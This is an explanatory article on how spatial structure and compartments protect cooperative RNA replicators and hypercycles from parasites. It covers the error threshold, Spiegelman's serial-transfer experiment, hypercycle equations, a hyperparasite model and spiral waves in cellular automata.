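# How spatial structure and compartments protect cooperative replicators from parasites

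## Replicators, cooperation and parasites

A replicator is anything that multiplies by copying and passes its structure on to the copies. Genes are replicators, and so are viruses, strands of RNA in a test tube and computer programs that write out their own code. Copies sometimes differ from the original, and the population evolves when these differences affect the speed of copying. Many replicators multiply only with help from others. A replicator that helps others is a cooperator, and one that takes help without giving any is a parasite. Since a parasite spends no time or resources on helping, it tends to multiply faster than the cooperators it depends on. Researchers studying the origin of life have long tried to explain how cooperators could survive this.

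The usual form of the problem comes from work on the "RNA world", an early stage of life in which RNA served as both genetic material and catalyst. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, rates the evidence for such a stage as very strong. An RNA strand is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, or letters. New letters pair with those of an existing strand, the template, and link up into a complementary strand. Copying the complement reproduces the original sequence. The catalyst that links the letters, called a replicase, may be a ribozyme (a catalytic RNA molecule) or a protein that an RNA strand encodes. Experimenters who use protein replicases usually call the cooperator a host. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, for example, the host RNA carries the replicase gene and the parasitic RNA lacks it.

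A population is well mixed if any replicator is equally likely to meet any other. In a well-mixed solution, a replicase copies whatever template it meets, so it helps both cooperators and parasites, but only the cooperators bear the burden of providing that help.

### Why copying another molecule is costly

Although a replicase comes out of the reaction unchanged, copying another strand takes time that it could have spent being copied itself. Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011) point out in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* that a molecule cannot serve as a template while it is copying another strand. A parasite never copies other strands, so it is always available as a template. It would therefore have an advantage even if replicases bound it no more readily than they bind each other.

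*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory case of the same conflict. QT45, a ribozyme of only 45 letters, can make its own complement and, in a separate reaction, a new copy of itself. It must fold up to act as a catalyst and lie open to act as a template. Its building blocks, which are three letters long, bind to open strands and hold them open, so a high concentration of them produces more templates and fewer working catalysts. The experimenters had to search for a concentration that left enough of both.

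If copying others reduces a molecule's own chance of being copied, selection should work against it even without parasites. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) tested this in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*. They simulated replicators on a grid and let one trait mutate, the rate at which a molecule binds to others in order to copy them. The rate fell because molecules that bound others less often spent more time as templates. Ordinary selection thus pushed cooperators towards parasitism. The rate settled at about 0.05 in the model's units, close to the minimum that could sustain the population and a little above the decay rate of 0.03. The population survived on the grid because any patch where the rate fell further died out and neighbours refilled it. When Colizzi and Hogeweg mixed the system, the whole population went extinct.

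### Spiegelman's experiment

*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) is the best-known demonstration of where selection for fast copying leads. The experiment used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and has an RNA genome. Inside a bacterium, that genome must encode the virus's coat and part of the replicase that copies it, among other things. Mills and colleagues removed these demands by putting viral RNA in a tube with purified replicase and a supply of nucleotides. They asked what would happen to the RNA if it had only to obey "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible.

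The experimenters used serial transfer. They kept the first tube, which held 0.25 millilitres, at 35°C for 20 minutes, then moved 0.02 millilitres into a fresh tube with new replicase and nucleotides, and repeated this for about 75 tubes. Strands that had been copied more times before a transfer had more descendants in the next tube. To maintain selection for faster copying, the experimenters shortened the incubation in steps to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes.

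RNA able to produce live virus disappeared after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, no strands of the original size were being made. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of the genome. Once synthesis was under way, the mass of RNA made per minute was 2.6 times that of the original. Because each strand was only 17 per cent as long, this meant about 15 times as many new strands. Random fragments of the genome cannot complete a round of copying, so the surviving strands were not just random fragments. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but still had the site that the replicase recognises.

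The experimenters supplied ready-made replicase with each new tube, so the short RNA was not living off a population of cooperators. Losing the replicase gene harmed nothing in the tube, and the short strands could keep multiplying for as long as the supply continued. The experiment does show that selection favours short strands without the gene when replicase is available to every template with the right recognition site. If the RNA were the only source of replicase, the same trend would eliminate the enzyme that replication depends on.

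### The error threshold

Copying errors create a second difficulty, which explains why theorists wanted cooperating replicators. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, worked out how long a sequence can be before errors destroy it faster than selection can restore it.

Let q be the probability that copying gets a single letter right. A strand of L letters then yields a perfect copy with probability q multiplied by itself L times, which for small error rates is close to e^(−L(1−q)). Let σ be the advantage of the best sequence, meaning how many times faster it multiplies than its mutants do. The best sequence can hold its place only if its perfect copies alone outpace the mutants, that is, if σ times the probability of a perfect copy is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

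L_max ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

Eigen's own formula has the smallest tolerable proportion of perfect copies where this version has 1/σ, but the content is the same.

If the best sequence multiplies ten times as fast as its mutants and copying gets one letter in a hundred wrong, the limit is about 230 letters, which is the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3) divided by 0.01. At that length roughly one copy in ten is perfect, so copying errors just cancel the tenfold advantage. At 300 letters only one copy in twenty is perfect, and the sequence disappears among its mutants even though it still multiplies ten times as fast as they do. A larger advantage helps little because the limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to 460 letters, whereas a tenfold improvement in accuracy raises it tenfold.

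Gianni and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.1 per cent per letter when the QT45 ribozyme made its complement. At that accuracy, and with the same tenfold advantage, the formula limits the length to about 39 letters, six fewer than QT45 has. In their more detailed model, which uses the measured performance of QT45's mutants, working variants make up under 0.5 per cent of the population at this accuracy. At 97.4 per cent accuracy, which another ribozyme has reached, the share would be about 12 per cent.

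The simple formula assumes that all mutants are equally bad. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* deals with the case in which many mutants still work, which loosens the limit. How much it loosens depends on the molecule. QT45 seems to benefit rather little, since most of the changes that Gianni and colleagues tested impaired it.

The formula also assumes that σ is greater than 1, and parasites break this assumption. If a mutant multiplies faster than the functional sequence, σ falls below 1, its logarithm is negative, and no length is sustainable at any accuracy. If a replicase copies every template it meets at the same rate, σ is 1 in a well-mixed solution, and the functional sequence survives only if copying is perfect. Higgs found the same result in a simulation in which replicases copied themselves, their complements and useless mutants. When he moved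 the strands to random positions at every step, the replicases died out unless the error rate was zero. Starting with a pure population does not help, because errors in copying cooperators can produce parasites.

### From one long sequence to several short ones

Even without parasites, the error threshold creates a circular problem known as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs a sophisticated replicase, which takes a long sequence to encode, but a long sequence can't be maintained without accurate copying. *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* groups the proposed solutions into two families. In one, sequence length and copying accuracy increase together in small steps. In the other, several short replicators coexist and together store information that no single strand could maintain.

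Dividing a message among several shorter strands greatly reduces the advantage each strand needs over its mutants. By the formula, a message of 600 letters with an error rate of 1 per cent per letter needs a more than 400-fold advantage as a single strand, but only about a 7.5-fold advantage for each strand if it is cut into three strands of 200 letters.

But the three strands now compete for the same letters. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) shows that if two replicators grow exponentially at rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their numbers changes as e^((r₁−r₂)t). With rates of 1.1 and 1.0 per hour, that ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000 in a hundred hours. Given enough time, any difference in rates leaves only one strand, and so a third of the message. To keep all three, something has to link their growth. The obvious candidate is mutual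 help, in which the copying of each strand depends on the presence of another. The hypercycle, a closed loop of replicators in which each helps the next, was the first worked-out scheme of this kind. In any such scheme, helping is again a disadvantage to the helper, which gives parasites an opening.

### Locality, grouping and what counts as resistance

This work has identified two defences, both of which depend on the population not being well mixed. The first is locality. If molecules move slowly, for instance because they stick to a mineral surface, a replicase mostly copies its neighbours, which tend to be its relatives. Parasites that use up the cooperators around them then have nothing to copy them. In Higgs's simulation, polymerases that stayed in place on a grid survived as long as fewer than about 14 per cent of copies carried a disabling error. The second defence is grouping. If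 membranes or droplets enclose small sets of replicators, the sets with many cooperators grow or contribute more than those overrun by parasites.

Multilevel selection underlies both. Selection acts at once among the replicators within a group and among the groups themselves, and the two levels can favour different replicators. In an invented example, each cooperator leaves as many copies as its group has cooperators, and each parasite leaves 1.5 times as many as that. One group starts with eight cooperators and two parasites, another with two cooperators and eight parasites. After a round of copying, the first group holds 64 cooperators and 24 parasites, and the second holds 4 and 24. The cooperators' share has fallen within both groups, from 80 to 73 per cent and from 20 to 14. Across the two groups combined, however, it has risen from 50 to 59 per cent, because the group with more cooperators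 produced so many more copies. If all twenty had shared one container, it would have dropped to 40 per cent. If the groups simply carry on as they are, parasites keep gaining in each of them, so the cooperators' overall gain lasts only if some process keeps producing new groups rich in cooperators. Much of the disagreement between models concerns what that process is and how often it has to act.

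Such models and experiments have four kinds of outcome. In a takeover, parasites destroy the cooperators and often, as a result, themselves. In delay, this still happens, but later than it would in a well-mixed population. In coexistence, both persist, and in purging, the parasites disappear. Matsumura, Kun and colleagues (2016), in *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites*, obtained takeover, delay and coexistence from the same RNA, depending on whether they enclosed it in droplets and selected among the droplets.

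Delayed collapse is hard to tell from coexistence, because the two look the same if an experiment stops early enough. A system may also purge one parasite and succumb to the next, since copying errors keep producing new ones. Szilágyi and colleagues call a community ecologically stable if a fixed set of replicators withstands outside disturbances, and evolutionarily stable if it also withstands new mutants. Ecological stability alone is of little use against parasites, so a result counts as resistance only if cooperators persist while new parasites keep arising.

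The same question applies to software, such as cooperating AI systems that can be copied. If some copies take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, would local interaction and grouping let the cooperators persist, or only delay the free riders' takeover?

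## The hypercycle and why parasites destroy it when well mixed

In 1971, Eigen introduced the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next. Eigen and Schuster began a longer treatment of it in *A principle of natural self-organization* (1977). They intended the ring to hold several short strands together.

Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, estimated that copying without enzymes could sustain strands of at most about 100 letters. They argued that even a crude system for translating RNA into protein would need at least four such strands, because it would need about four kinds of amino acid. In their ring, each strand encodes a protein that copies the next strand. They devised this scheme before anyone knew of ribozymes, which could do the copying directly. The simple equations below cover both cases.

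### How the ring holds its members together

Let x_i be the share of the population that belongs to member i. The simplest hypercycle obeys

dx_i/dt = x_i (k_i x_(i−1) − φ)

The left side is the rate at which member i's share changes. The bracket is multiplied by x_i because every molecule of member i can serve as a template. Inside the bracket, x_(i−1) is the share of the previous member, which helps copy member i, and k_i measures how quickly that help produces new copies. For member 1, the previous member is the last one in the ring.

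The remaining term, φ, stands for dilution. Eigen and Schuster imagined a reactor with a steady supply of building blocks and an outflow that removes surplus strands, so the total amount stays constant. The outflow removes the same fraction of every kind of strand, which is why φ has no subscript. φ equals the total production of the ring, the sum of k_i x_i x_(i−1) over all members. A member's share rises when its copying rate per molecule is above the average, φ, and falls when it is below.

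Suppose that A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, and that the constants k for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 4. If three independent replicators had these growth rates, C would eliminate the other two. In the ring, the shares settle at about 29 per cent for A, 14 per cent for B and 57 per cent for C, and every member then grows at the same rate, 0.57. C is common because A responds weakly to help and so needs more of it to grow as fast as the others. If any member starts to grow faster than the rest, its helper soon becomes too scarce to sustain that growth.

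Whether the shares settle like this depends on how many members the ring has. Take n members with every k equal to 1, so that each has a share of 1/n at the steady state, and disturb them slightly. If u_i is the deviation of member i, then to a first approximation

du_i/dt = u_(i−1) / n

A surplus in one member therefore feeds a surplus in the next. The most persistent disturbance is a single wave around the ring, with neighbouring members 360°/n out of phase. This wave grows or shrinks at the rate cos(360°/n)/n.

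A ring of two settles without oscillating. In a ring of three, neighbours are 120 degrees apart and the cosine is −0.5. When a member is in surplus, its helper tends to be in deficit, so the surplus fades and the ring spirals in to its steady state. In a ring of four, the cosine is zero, so the outcome depends on the smaller terms that the approximation ignores, which damp the disturbance slowly. In a ring of five, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and the cosine is about +0.31, so a member in surplus usually has a helper in surplus too, and the disturbance grows. Rings of five or more never settle after a disturbance, and each member becomes common in turn. Unequal constants alter the shares and the speed, but permanent oscillation still begins at five members.

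Oscillation alone does not eliminate any member of the ring in these equations. Stadler and Stadler (2002), in *Molecular Replicator Dynamics*, note that a hypercycle keeps all its members indefinitely, whereas an open chain of helpers cannot. But the equations treat amounts as continuous, and in a real population a member that falls to a handful of molecules can disappear by chance. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, list the limited size of stable hypercycles and their vulnerability to parasites among the model's known problems. They also knew of no laboratory demonstration of a hypercycle, since they did not count a cooperative network of ribozyme fragments produced in a 2012 experiment.

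The ring can work only if its members are highly concentrated. Eigen and Schuster's fuller equation includes copying without help, which dominates in a dilute solution because helpers rarely meet templates. The members then compete as independent replicators, and only the fastest survives. Members must also help each other more than they help themselves, since two replicators coexist stably only if each copies the other better than it copies itself. Random sets of interactions rarely allow such coexistence. In the numerical surveys that Stadler and Stadler describe, the probability that all members of a random network persist falls at least fourfold with each added member.

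### Why an established ring shuts out newcomers

Doubling the number of every member of the ring doubles both the templates and the helpers, so output quadruples for as long as the building blocks last. If C is the total amount of the ring and q is its efficiency, then dC/dt = qC². Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

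Eigen and Schuster's example from nature is Qβ, the virus that Spiegelman's group used. Its RNA encodes a protein that joins three proteins of the infected bacterium to form the replicase, which then copies the viral RNA. Each new strand is both a template and a source of more replicase, so the RNA multiplies faster than exponentially. Eigen and Schuster regard this as a rather trivial hypercycle with a single member.

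Growth of this kind favours whichever ring is already common. If two separate rings with efficiencies q_1 and q_2 share a reactor, the ratio of their amounts changes as

d/dt ln(C_2/C_1) = q_2 C_2 − q_1 C_1

A newcomer ten times as efficient as the established ring increases its share only if it already makes up more than one-eleventh of the population. If it starts as one molecule in a million, it has to be about a million times as efficient. Under exponential growth, the outcome would not depend on the starting amounts, so a newcomer with a 1 per cent advantage could win however rare it was at first.

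Eigen and Schuster spoke of "once for ever" decisions, which they proposed as a reason why life has a single genetic code. Such decisions are also a serious handicap, because a poor ring that arrives first can keep out a much better one. Schuster (2012), in *How universal is Darwin's principle?*, therefore lists hypercycles among the systems that reproduce without behaving in a Darwinian way.

A ring can still change by taking in a mutant of one of its own members. Szostak and colleagues give two conditions for inserting a new member N between A and B: A must copy N better than it copies B, and N must copy B better than A does. A mutant that meets only the first condition is a parasite, because it receives help from A and provides none in return. Szostak and colleagues also repeat an early argument that such mutants are no threat because the nonlinear growth of the other members stops the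 parasitic branch from growing. A short derivation shows that this argument fails for any parasite that meets the first condition.

### How a parasite takes over

Let x_p be the share of a parasite that receives help from member i−1, just as member i does. Its equation has the same form as that of member i:

dx_p/dt = x_p (k_p x_(i−1) − φ)

The dilution term φ now includes the production of parasites as well. Dividing each equation by the share of the replicator concerned gives the two growth rates per molecule. Subtracting one from the other removes φ:

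d/dt ln(x_p/x_i) = (k_p − k_i) x_(i−1)

Since x_(i−1) is never negative, the sign depends only on k_p and k_i. If the helper copies the parasite better than it copies member i, the parasite gains on member i at every moment, however rare it is at first. The nonlinear growth that shuts out a rival ring, which has to bring its own helpers, does not shut out the parasite, because that growth comes from the helper and the helper copies both templates.

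In one example, the ring of A, B and C has all constants equal to 1, and A copies the parasite 20 per cent faster than it copies B (k_p = 1.2). The parasite starts at one molecule for every thousand of B. A molecule in the ring is copied about once every three units of time.

| Time | Parasites per molecule of B | Share of each of A, B and C | Share of the parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 33.3% | 0.03% |
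| 35 | 0.01 | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| 70 | 0.1 | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| 109 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 188 | 10 | 7.7% | 77% |
| 673 | 100 | 1.0% | 97% |

The ring looks healthy for the first 70 time units, although the parasite is already certain to destroy it. A smaller advantage would only delay this; if A copied the parasite 2 per cent faster than it copied B, every time in the table would be ten times as long.

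In Stadler and Stadler's account, the parasite eliminates B, which turns the ring into an open chain. The other members then die out, and the parasite disappears last because it cannot copy itself. In the worked example, A, B and C instead shrink together because they start with equal shares and equal constants. The reactor keeps the total constant, so the parasite ends up with nearly all of it, but copying slows almost to a halt as the helpers become rare.

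Decay then completes the collapse. Suppose every molecule breaks down at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. Around time 250, production can no longer replace the losses, even with the outflow closed, and the population starts to shrink. Helpers and templates then meet less often, so production falls faster than the population does. The parasite disappears along with the ring. In a small population, this could happen sooner if chance removed the last molecule of A, B or C.

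The derivation assumes that B and the parasite have access to the same amount of A, which good mixing ensures. In spatial hypercycles, molecules meet mainly their neighbours, so B and the parasite can have access to different amounts of A.

The early argument holds for a parasite that A copies less well than it copies B. With k_p at 0.8, the sign reverses and the parasite disappears. The ring therefore resists these parasites, which may be why some accounts still credit it with selecting against parasitic branches. But copying errors can also produce parasites that A copies better than B, and a single type with k_p above k_i is enough to destroy the ring.

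### Short-circuits

A mutant can also damage a hypercycle while still helping the next member. In a ring of five, member 1 helps 2, 2 helps 3, and so on round to 5, which helps 1. Suppose a mutant of member 5 still receives help from 4 and still helps 1, but member 2 now also recognises it and copies it with constant h. The mutant gains on the original member 5 at the rate h x_2, which is always positive, so the mutant replaces the original.

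The mutant then competes with member 3 for the attention of member 2. If all the other constants equal k, it gains on member 3 at the rate

k x_4 + (h − k) x_2

If h is greater than k, both terms are positive and member 3 dies out. Member 4 then loses its only helper and dies out too. Members 1, 2 and the mutant 5 remain and form a working ring of three. If each strand has 100 letters, the set now carries 300 letters instead of 500.

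Stadler and Stadler distinguish such short-cuts from true parasites, which they define as dead ends that contribute nothing to the network's upkeep. A parasite that receives more catalytic help than the member it competes with destroys the ring and then dies out itself. A short-cut leaves a smaller ring that still copies itself and, with only three members, no longer oscillates. But the information held by the lost members is gone, and selection cannot recover it because the shorter ring survives without it.

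### Selection does not reward better help

The formula for the parasite also shows a weakness that would remain even if every mutant kept helping. B's success relative to a competitor depends on how well A copies each of them, not on how well B copies C.

A mutant of B that copies C twice as fast but is a 1 per cent worse template for A will decline relative to ordinary B. The mutant benefits the whole ring, because more C means more A, and more A means faster copying of B. But the extra A is equally available to ordinary B, which is the better template. While A's share is one-third, the ratio of mutant to ordinary B halves about every 200 units of time. A mutant that copied C half as fast but was a slightly better template for A would spread.

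The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith raised this objection in *Nature* in 1979. He argued that selection would favour an RNA that was a better target for the replicase that copies it, but not one that encoded a better replicase for the next member. Carsten Bresch, Ursula Niesert and Dieter Harnasch reached a similar conclusion in 1980. Niesert, Harnasch and Bresch (1981), in *Origin of Life Between Scylla and Charybdis*, restated the objection in terms of the RNA's three functions: encoding a replicase, serving as a target for the previous member's replicase and, in some cases, carrying amino acids for translation. Selection improves only the RNA's function as a target. They concluded that hypercycles are generally weak at overcoming the uncooperative mutants that copying errors keep producing.

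In 1982, Eigen and Schuster distinguished mutations that make an RNA a better target from mutations that improve the protein it encodes. They conceded the main point, that in a homogeneous solution a better protein does not specifically favour the gene that encodes it, but speeds up the copying of other genes or of everything. Slow diffusion would keep some of the benefit near the mutant, but they thought this effect too weak to support selection and considered compartments the real solution.

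Both sides thought that replicators would eventually need enclosure, but they disagreed about whether the hypercycle was needed as well. Bresch and colleagues proposed to do without it and enclose the genes in "packages", small compartments that hold a few RNA molecules and proteins and occasionally split in two. One replicase copies all the genes in a package. Because the genes descend from a common ancestor, they all have the same target for the replicase, so it has no systematic preference among them. A better replicase benefits only the genes in its own package, and a package that lacks one of the genes dies out, so selection can act on the package as a whole.

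Eigen's group replied that compartments could assist hypercycles but could not replace them. In an earlier discussion of translation, Eigen and Schuster had rejected a single shared replicase because nothing would then control the relative amounts of the genes. Their 1982 paper adds practical difficulties. A compartment must let building blocks in, keep large molecules from escaping, and divide in step with the copying of its contents. Some daughters still receive an incomplete set of genes, so compartments must multiply faster to make up for these losses, which reduces the copying errors they can tolerate. Eigen and Schuster concluded that life adopted compartments "as soon as necessary, but as late as possible".

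Some of these worries were justified. Niesert and colleagues themselves found that packages could have preserved no more than three different genes at the origin of life, given the error rates they thought plausible. Szostak and colleagues also acknowledge that packages leave the error threshold unsolved. But later work contradicted Eigen's group on whether compartments need a hypercycle inside them. According to the same review, simulations showed that compartments could hold competing genes together without one, and that enclosed hypercycles were more sensitive to harmful mutations than simple packages. The ring's specific links may contribute to this sensitivity, since each one has to survive mutation.

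### Why new parasites keep appearing

Maynard Smith's objection concerns how selection acts on a mutant once it exists. Whether such mutants must arise depends on copying accuracy. A strand usually needs a particular sequence to fold into a working catalyst, but many damaged versions can still serve as templates, so copying errors keep producing parasites, as they did in Higgs's simulation.

Eugene Koonin and colleagues argued in 2017 that parasite-free states are evolutionarily unstable. In *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks*, Pirovino, Iseli and colleagues (2025) draw on that work to reject the idea of a perfectly selective replicase, one that copies only functional strands. In their account, a replicase that copied only itself and its complement would quickly lose its activity through mutation. A replicase that tolerates some variation in its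 templates will also copy some useless ones.

A constant supply of parasites makes the condition for the ring's survival stricter. Let μ be the fraction of B's copies that turn out as parasites, and assume that parasites never mutate back. Equal copying is then fatal, as the error threshold already implied. If A copies the parasite less well than B, the ratio of parasites to B can settle at

x_p/x_i = μ k_i / (k_i(1 − μ) − k_p)

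With k_i = 1, k_p = 0.9 and μ = 0.01, this gives about one parasite for every nine molecules of B, which the ring can survive. At k_p = 0.99 the denominator is zero and no balance exists. The ring therefore fails even against a parasite that is a slightly worse template than B, if errors produce enough parasites.

In a well-mixed hypercycle, copying errors produce parasites and selection does not reward cooperators for helping. If copying were perfect, cooperators could last indefinitely even without that reward, because no parasite would arise to exploit them. Errors would still produce parasites if selection rewarded help strongly enough, but the parasites would remain a minority.

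In simulations that leave out such damaged mutants, networks of interacting replicators can gain species. In work that Stadler and Stadler summarise, researchers repeatedly added slightly altered copies of existing members to a network, and the number of coexisting species rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of mutations. When the researchers added unrelated invaders instead, the network repeatedly collapsed. Stadler and Stadler caution that the slightly altered copies may not be realistic, because some real mutants would lose all catalytic activity but remain good templates. When they wrote, there was little systematic work on parasites in such networks.

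### Could parasites of parasites protect a well-mixed system?

Pirovino and colleagues describe a possible exception to the rule that well-mixed systems fail. They model a replicase and its complementary strand, which does no copying, using the standard equations for enzymes that bind a molecule before acting on it. The model has no spatial structure or compartments. A replicase that has bound one template is unavailable to others, so parasites do harm by occupying replicases as well as by using up resources.

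In the model, the replicase and its complement reach a stable level when there are no parasites. When one in every hundred copies of these strands is a parasite, parasites overwhelm the system. The replicase binds and copies them about as readily as its own strands, and each parasite uses only a fifth as much of the habitat's capacity because it is shorter. The system collapses sooner when parasites flow in from a neighbouring habitat.

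Next, the modellers add a hyperparasite, a still shorter molecule that binds to parasites. A bound parasite cannot occupy the replicase, so the replicase is free to copy its own strands again. With moderate binding, the replicase recovers, although hyperparasites become the most common molecules and many parasites remain. With binding ten times tighter, the replicase and its complement return to about their level before parasites appeared, and all the molecules coexist.

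Taken as a universal rule, then, the claim that a well-mixed system must fail is wrong. The hypercycle formula shows what has changed. If F is the amount of hyperparasite and it removes parasites from copying at a rate h per unit of F, an approximate version for the ring becomes

d/dt ln(x_p/x_i) = (k_p − k_i) x_(i−1) − hF

In the earlier example, A's share was one-third and the parasite's advantage was 0.2, so the parasite would stop gaining once hF exceeded about 0.067. Anything else that hinders parasites more than cooperators would have the same effect. Parasites destroy a well-mixed system when they differ from cooperators only in the help they give and in how quickly the replicase copies them.

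The protection in Pirovino and colleagues' model depends heavily on their assumptions about the hyperparasite. The replicase hardly binds it, with a rate constant 20,000 times smaller than for the parasite. If the replicase bound it readily, the hyperparasite would be a second parasite. They describe the hyperparasite as a highly efficient template, but in their equations it never serves as one. New hyperparasites appear only as a by-product when the replicase copies a parasite.

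The rate at which hyperparasites form also matters. The modellers set it so that copying parasites yields three hyperparasites for every two parasites. They present hyperparasites as mutants of parasites, but this rate is far above the 1 per cent at which errors turn the replicase's own strands into parasites. If the yield were below one hyperparasite per parasite, there would always be fewer hyperparasites than parasites, and some parasites would remain free to occupy the replicase. The constants do not come from measurements on a single experimental system, and the modellers say that they did not validate them against one. They report that small changes to the constants leave the qualitative result intact, which suggests that the exact values are not critical but does not test the underlying assumptions.

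Pirovino and colleagues also point to living trios, such as bacteria, the viruses that infect them, and smaller genetic elements that exploit those viruses. They make it plausible that parasites of parasites can persist for a long time, but they are weak evidence about a well-mixed solution because each bacterial cell encloses its own genes.

The biggest gap is that the parasite in the model cannot evolve. Suppose a mutant parasite appears that the replicase copies as before but hyperparasites cannot bind. In the simplified formula, it gains on the ordinary parasite at the rate hF, so it spreads faster when the hyperparasites protect the replicase better. A parasite that merely produced fewer hyperparasites would gain no such advantage in a well-mixed solution, because hyperparasites from every source would attack both it and the ordinary parasite equally. The defence is therefore more likely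 to fail because a parasite escapes binding. To survive, the system would need new hyperparasites that could bind each new parasite, and the model has no process that produces them.

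## Spiral waves in spatial hypercycles

If molecules interact only with their neighbours, member B of a hypercycle may have more of its helper, A, nearby than a parasite that also depends on A. Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles with such local interactions in *Spiral wave structure in pre-biotic evolution* (1991). Hypercycles with enough members formed rotating spirals, which drove out parasites that would have destroyed the same hypercycles in a stirred solution.

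### The rules of the 1991 model

The model is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a few states. The same rule determines every cell's next state from its present state and the states of the cells around it. The rule does not describe spirals, so any large pattern has to come from many local steps.

In *Spatial Dynamics and the Evolution of Enzyme Production*, Rosas and Fontanari restate the rules in detail before adapting them. A cell either holds one molecule or is empty, and an empty cell contains the building blocks for one new molecule. At each step, every molecule has a fixed probability of decaying, which leaves its cell empty.

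Molecules are copied only into empty cells. The molecules in the four cells that share a side with an empty cell compete to fill it, and each has a weight. This weight is small without help, and each helper adds a much larger amount if it lies in one of the four cells that touch both the molecule being copied and the empty cell. Staying empty also has a weight. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

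An example with invented weights shows how much helpers matter. An empty cell has a weight of 10 for staying empty, and each neighbouring molecule has a weight of 1 for copying itself into the cell, plus 100 for each helper nearby. The cell has a molecule of B above it and a molecule of D to its left, and its other two neighbours are empty. B has a molecule of A on each side to help it, while D has no C nearby. B's weight is therefore 201 and D's is 1, so B fills the cell with a probability of about 95 per cent and D with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. Without the two molecules of A, B and D would each have a probability of about 8 per cent, and the cell would most likely stay empty.

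Finally, the molecules move. A common method divides the grid into two-by-two blocks of cells, gives each block a random quarter-turn left or right, and shifts the block boundaries before the next turn. More turns per step mean faster diffusion. With enough turns, every molecule would soon meet every other, and the model would behave like a stirred solution.

The rules do not reward a helper. Rosas and Fontanari point out that helping even puts the helper at a local disadvantage, because the new molecule will later compete with it for any cell that becomes empty between them.

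### How the spirals form

Suppose a region of A borders a region of B. When a cell near the border empties, B usually fills it, because A is close enough to help. The border therefore moves into A's region. Farther back, B has no A nearby and cannot replace its losses. C fills those cells instead, because B helps it, so C advances into B's region from behind. The members of the ring end up in a series of bands, each moving into the band of its helper.

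If all the bands meet at one point, each band follows its helper around that point and the whole pattern rotates. The outer part of a band has farther to travel than the inner part but advances at about the same speed, so it falls behind and the band bends into a spiral arm. A, B, C and the rest pass through a fixed cell in the arm in order, over and over.

This succession is the spatial counterpart of the permanent oscillation in well-mixed rings of five or more members, and it begins at about the same ring length. Boerlijst and Hogeweg (1995) report in *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions* that any ring of at least five members forms spirals if the help is strong compared with its cost. Hogeweg's lecture notes *Prebiotic evolution* (2025) show disordered waves in rings of four and indicate that spirals become reliably stable only in rings with well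 over five members.

An oscillating member can disappear by chance while it is rare. Spirals also remove this danger, because every member is always common somewhere in a spiral. *Spatio-temporal Dynamics in the Origin of Genetic Information* credits the spirals with preventing the loss of whole species as well as with resisting parasites.

### Why a parasite in an arm dies

Suppose a parasite appears in the arm of a spiral and receives more help from A than B does. It can multiply quickly only where it borders A. A's band lies on the side away from the centre, so the parasite advances outward alongside B. The members on its inner side give it no help, so it cannot grow back towards the centre. It may spread along the edge of A's band and displace B there, but the band keeps moving outward.

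At the edge of the spiral, the bands run into those of a neighbouring spiral and vanish. The parasite loses its supply of A and decays, while the centre keeps producing parasite-free bands. Extra help from A does not save the parasite, and may even make it disappear sooner by speeding its advance.

Hogeweg's notes describe the core of a spiral as the source of all offspring in the long run. A molecule in an arm can have many descendants, but all of them eventually reach the edge and die out. The parasite's advantage over B would be decisive in a stirred solution, but in an arm it affects only lineages that will die out anyway.

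A parasite at the centre is far more dangerous. All the members meet there, so A is always within reach, and no wave carries the parasite away. If the parasite eliminates B at the centre, the spiral can no longer produce new bands, and the existing ones travel outward and disappear. Neighbouring spirals can then spread into the space they leave, but if there are none, the whole system dies.

The length of the ring affects its resistance to parasites as well as its ability to form spirals. Jack and Brockmann offer an interactive version of the model with rings of three, six or nine members. Parasites added to a ring of three spread in growing patches, leave empty cells and eventually kill everything. Rings of six and nine usually survive. Stephan-Otto Attolini and Stadler (2004), in *Evolving Towards the Hypercycle*, likewise put the minimum for resistance at six members and cite earlier work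 in which parasites quickly destroyed rings of three to five. A ring of five can therefore form spirals and still be destroyed by parasites.

### Selection among spirals

Spirals compete for space, and the ones that rotate faster win. Suppose two spirals have their centres 100 cells apart and their waves travel one cell per step. One sends out a wave every 20 steps and the other every 25. If they start together, their first waves meet about halfway. With each later pair of waves, the faster spiral's lead grows by five steps, which moves the meeting point 2.5 cells towards the slower spiral. After about 20 waves, the meeting point reaches the slower spiral's centre, and the faster spiral takes over the whole area.

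This competition can favour traits that are bad for the molecules that have them, most clearly early death. A molecule that decays sooner has less time to be a template, so ordinary selection should eliminate it. But C can move into B's band only as cells there fall empty. Faster decay lets the bands follow each other more quickly, so a spiral with short-lived molecules at its core can rotate faster and displace its neighbours. Hogeweg reports positive selection for early death in the spatial model, up to a point near the boundary between orderly spirals and disorder.

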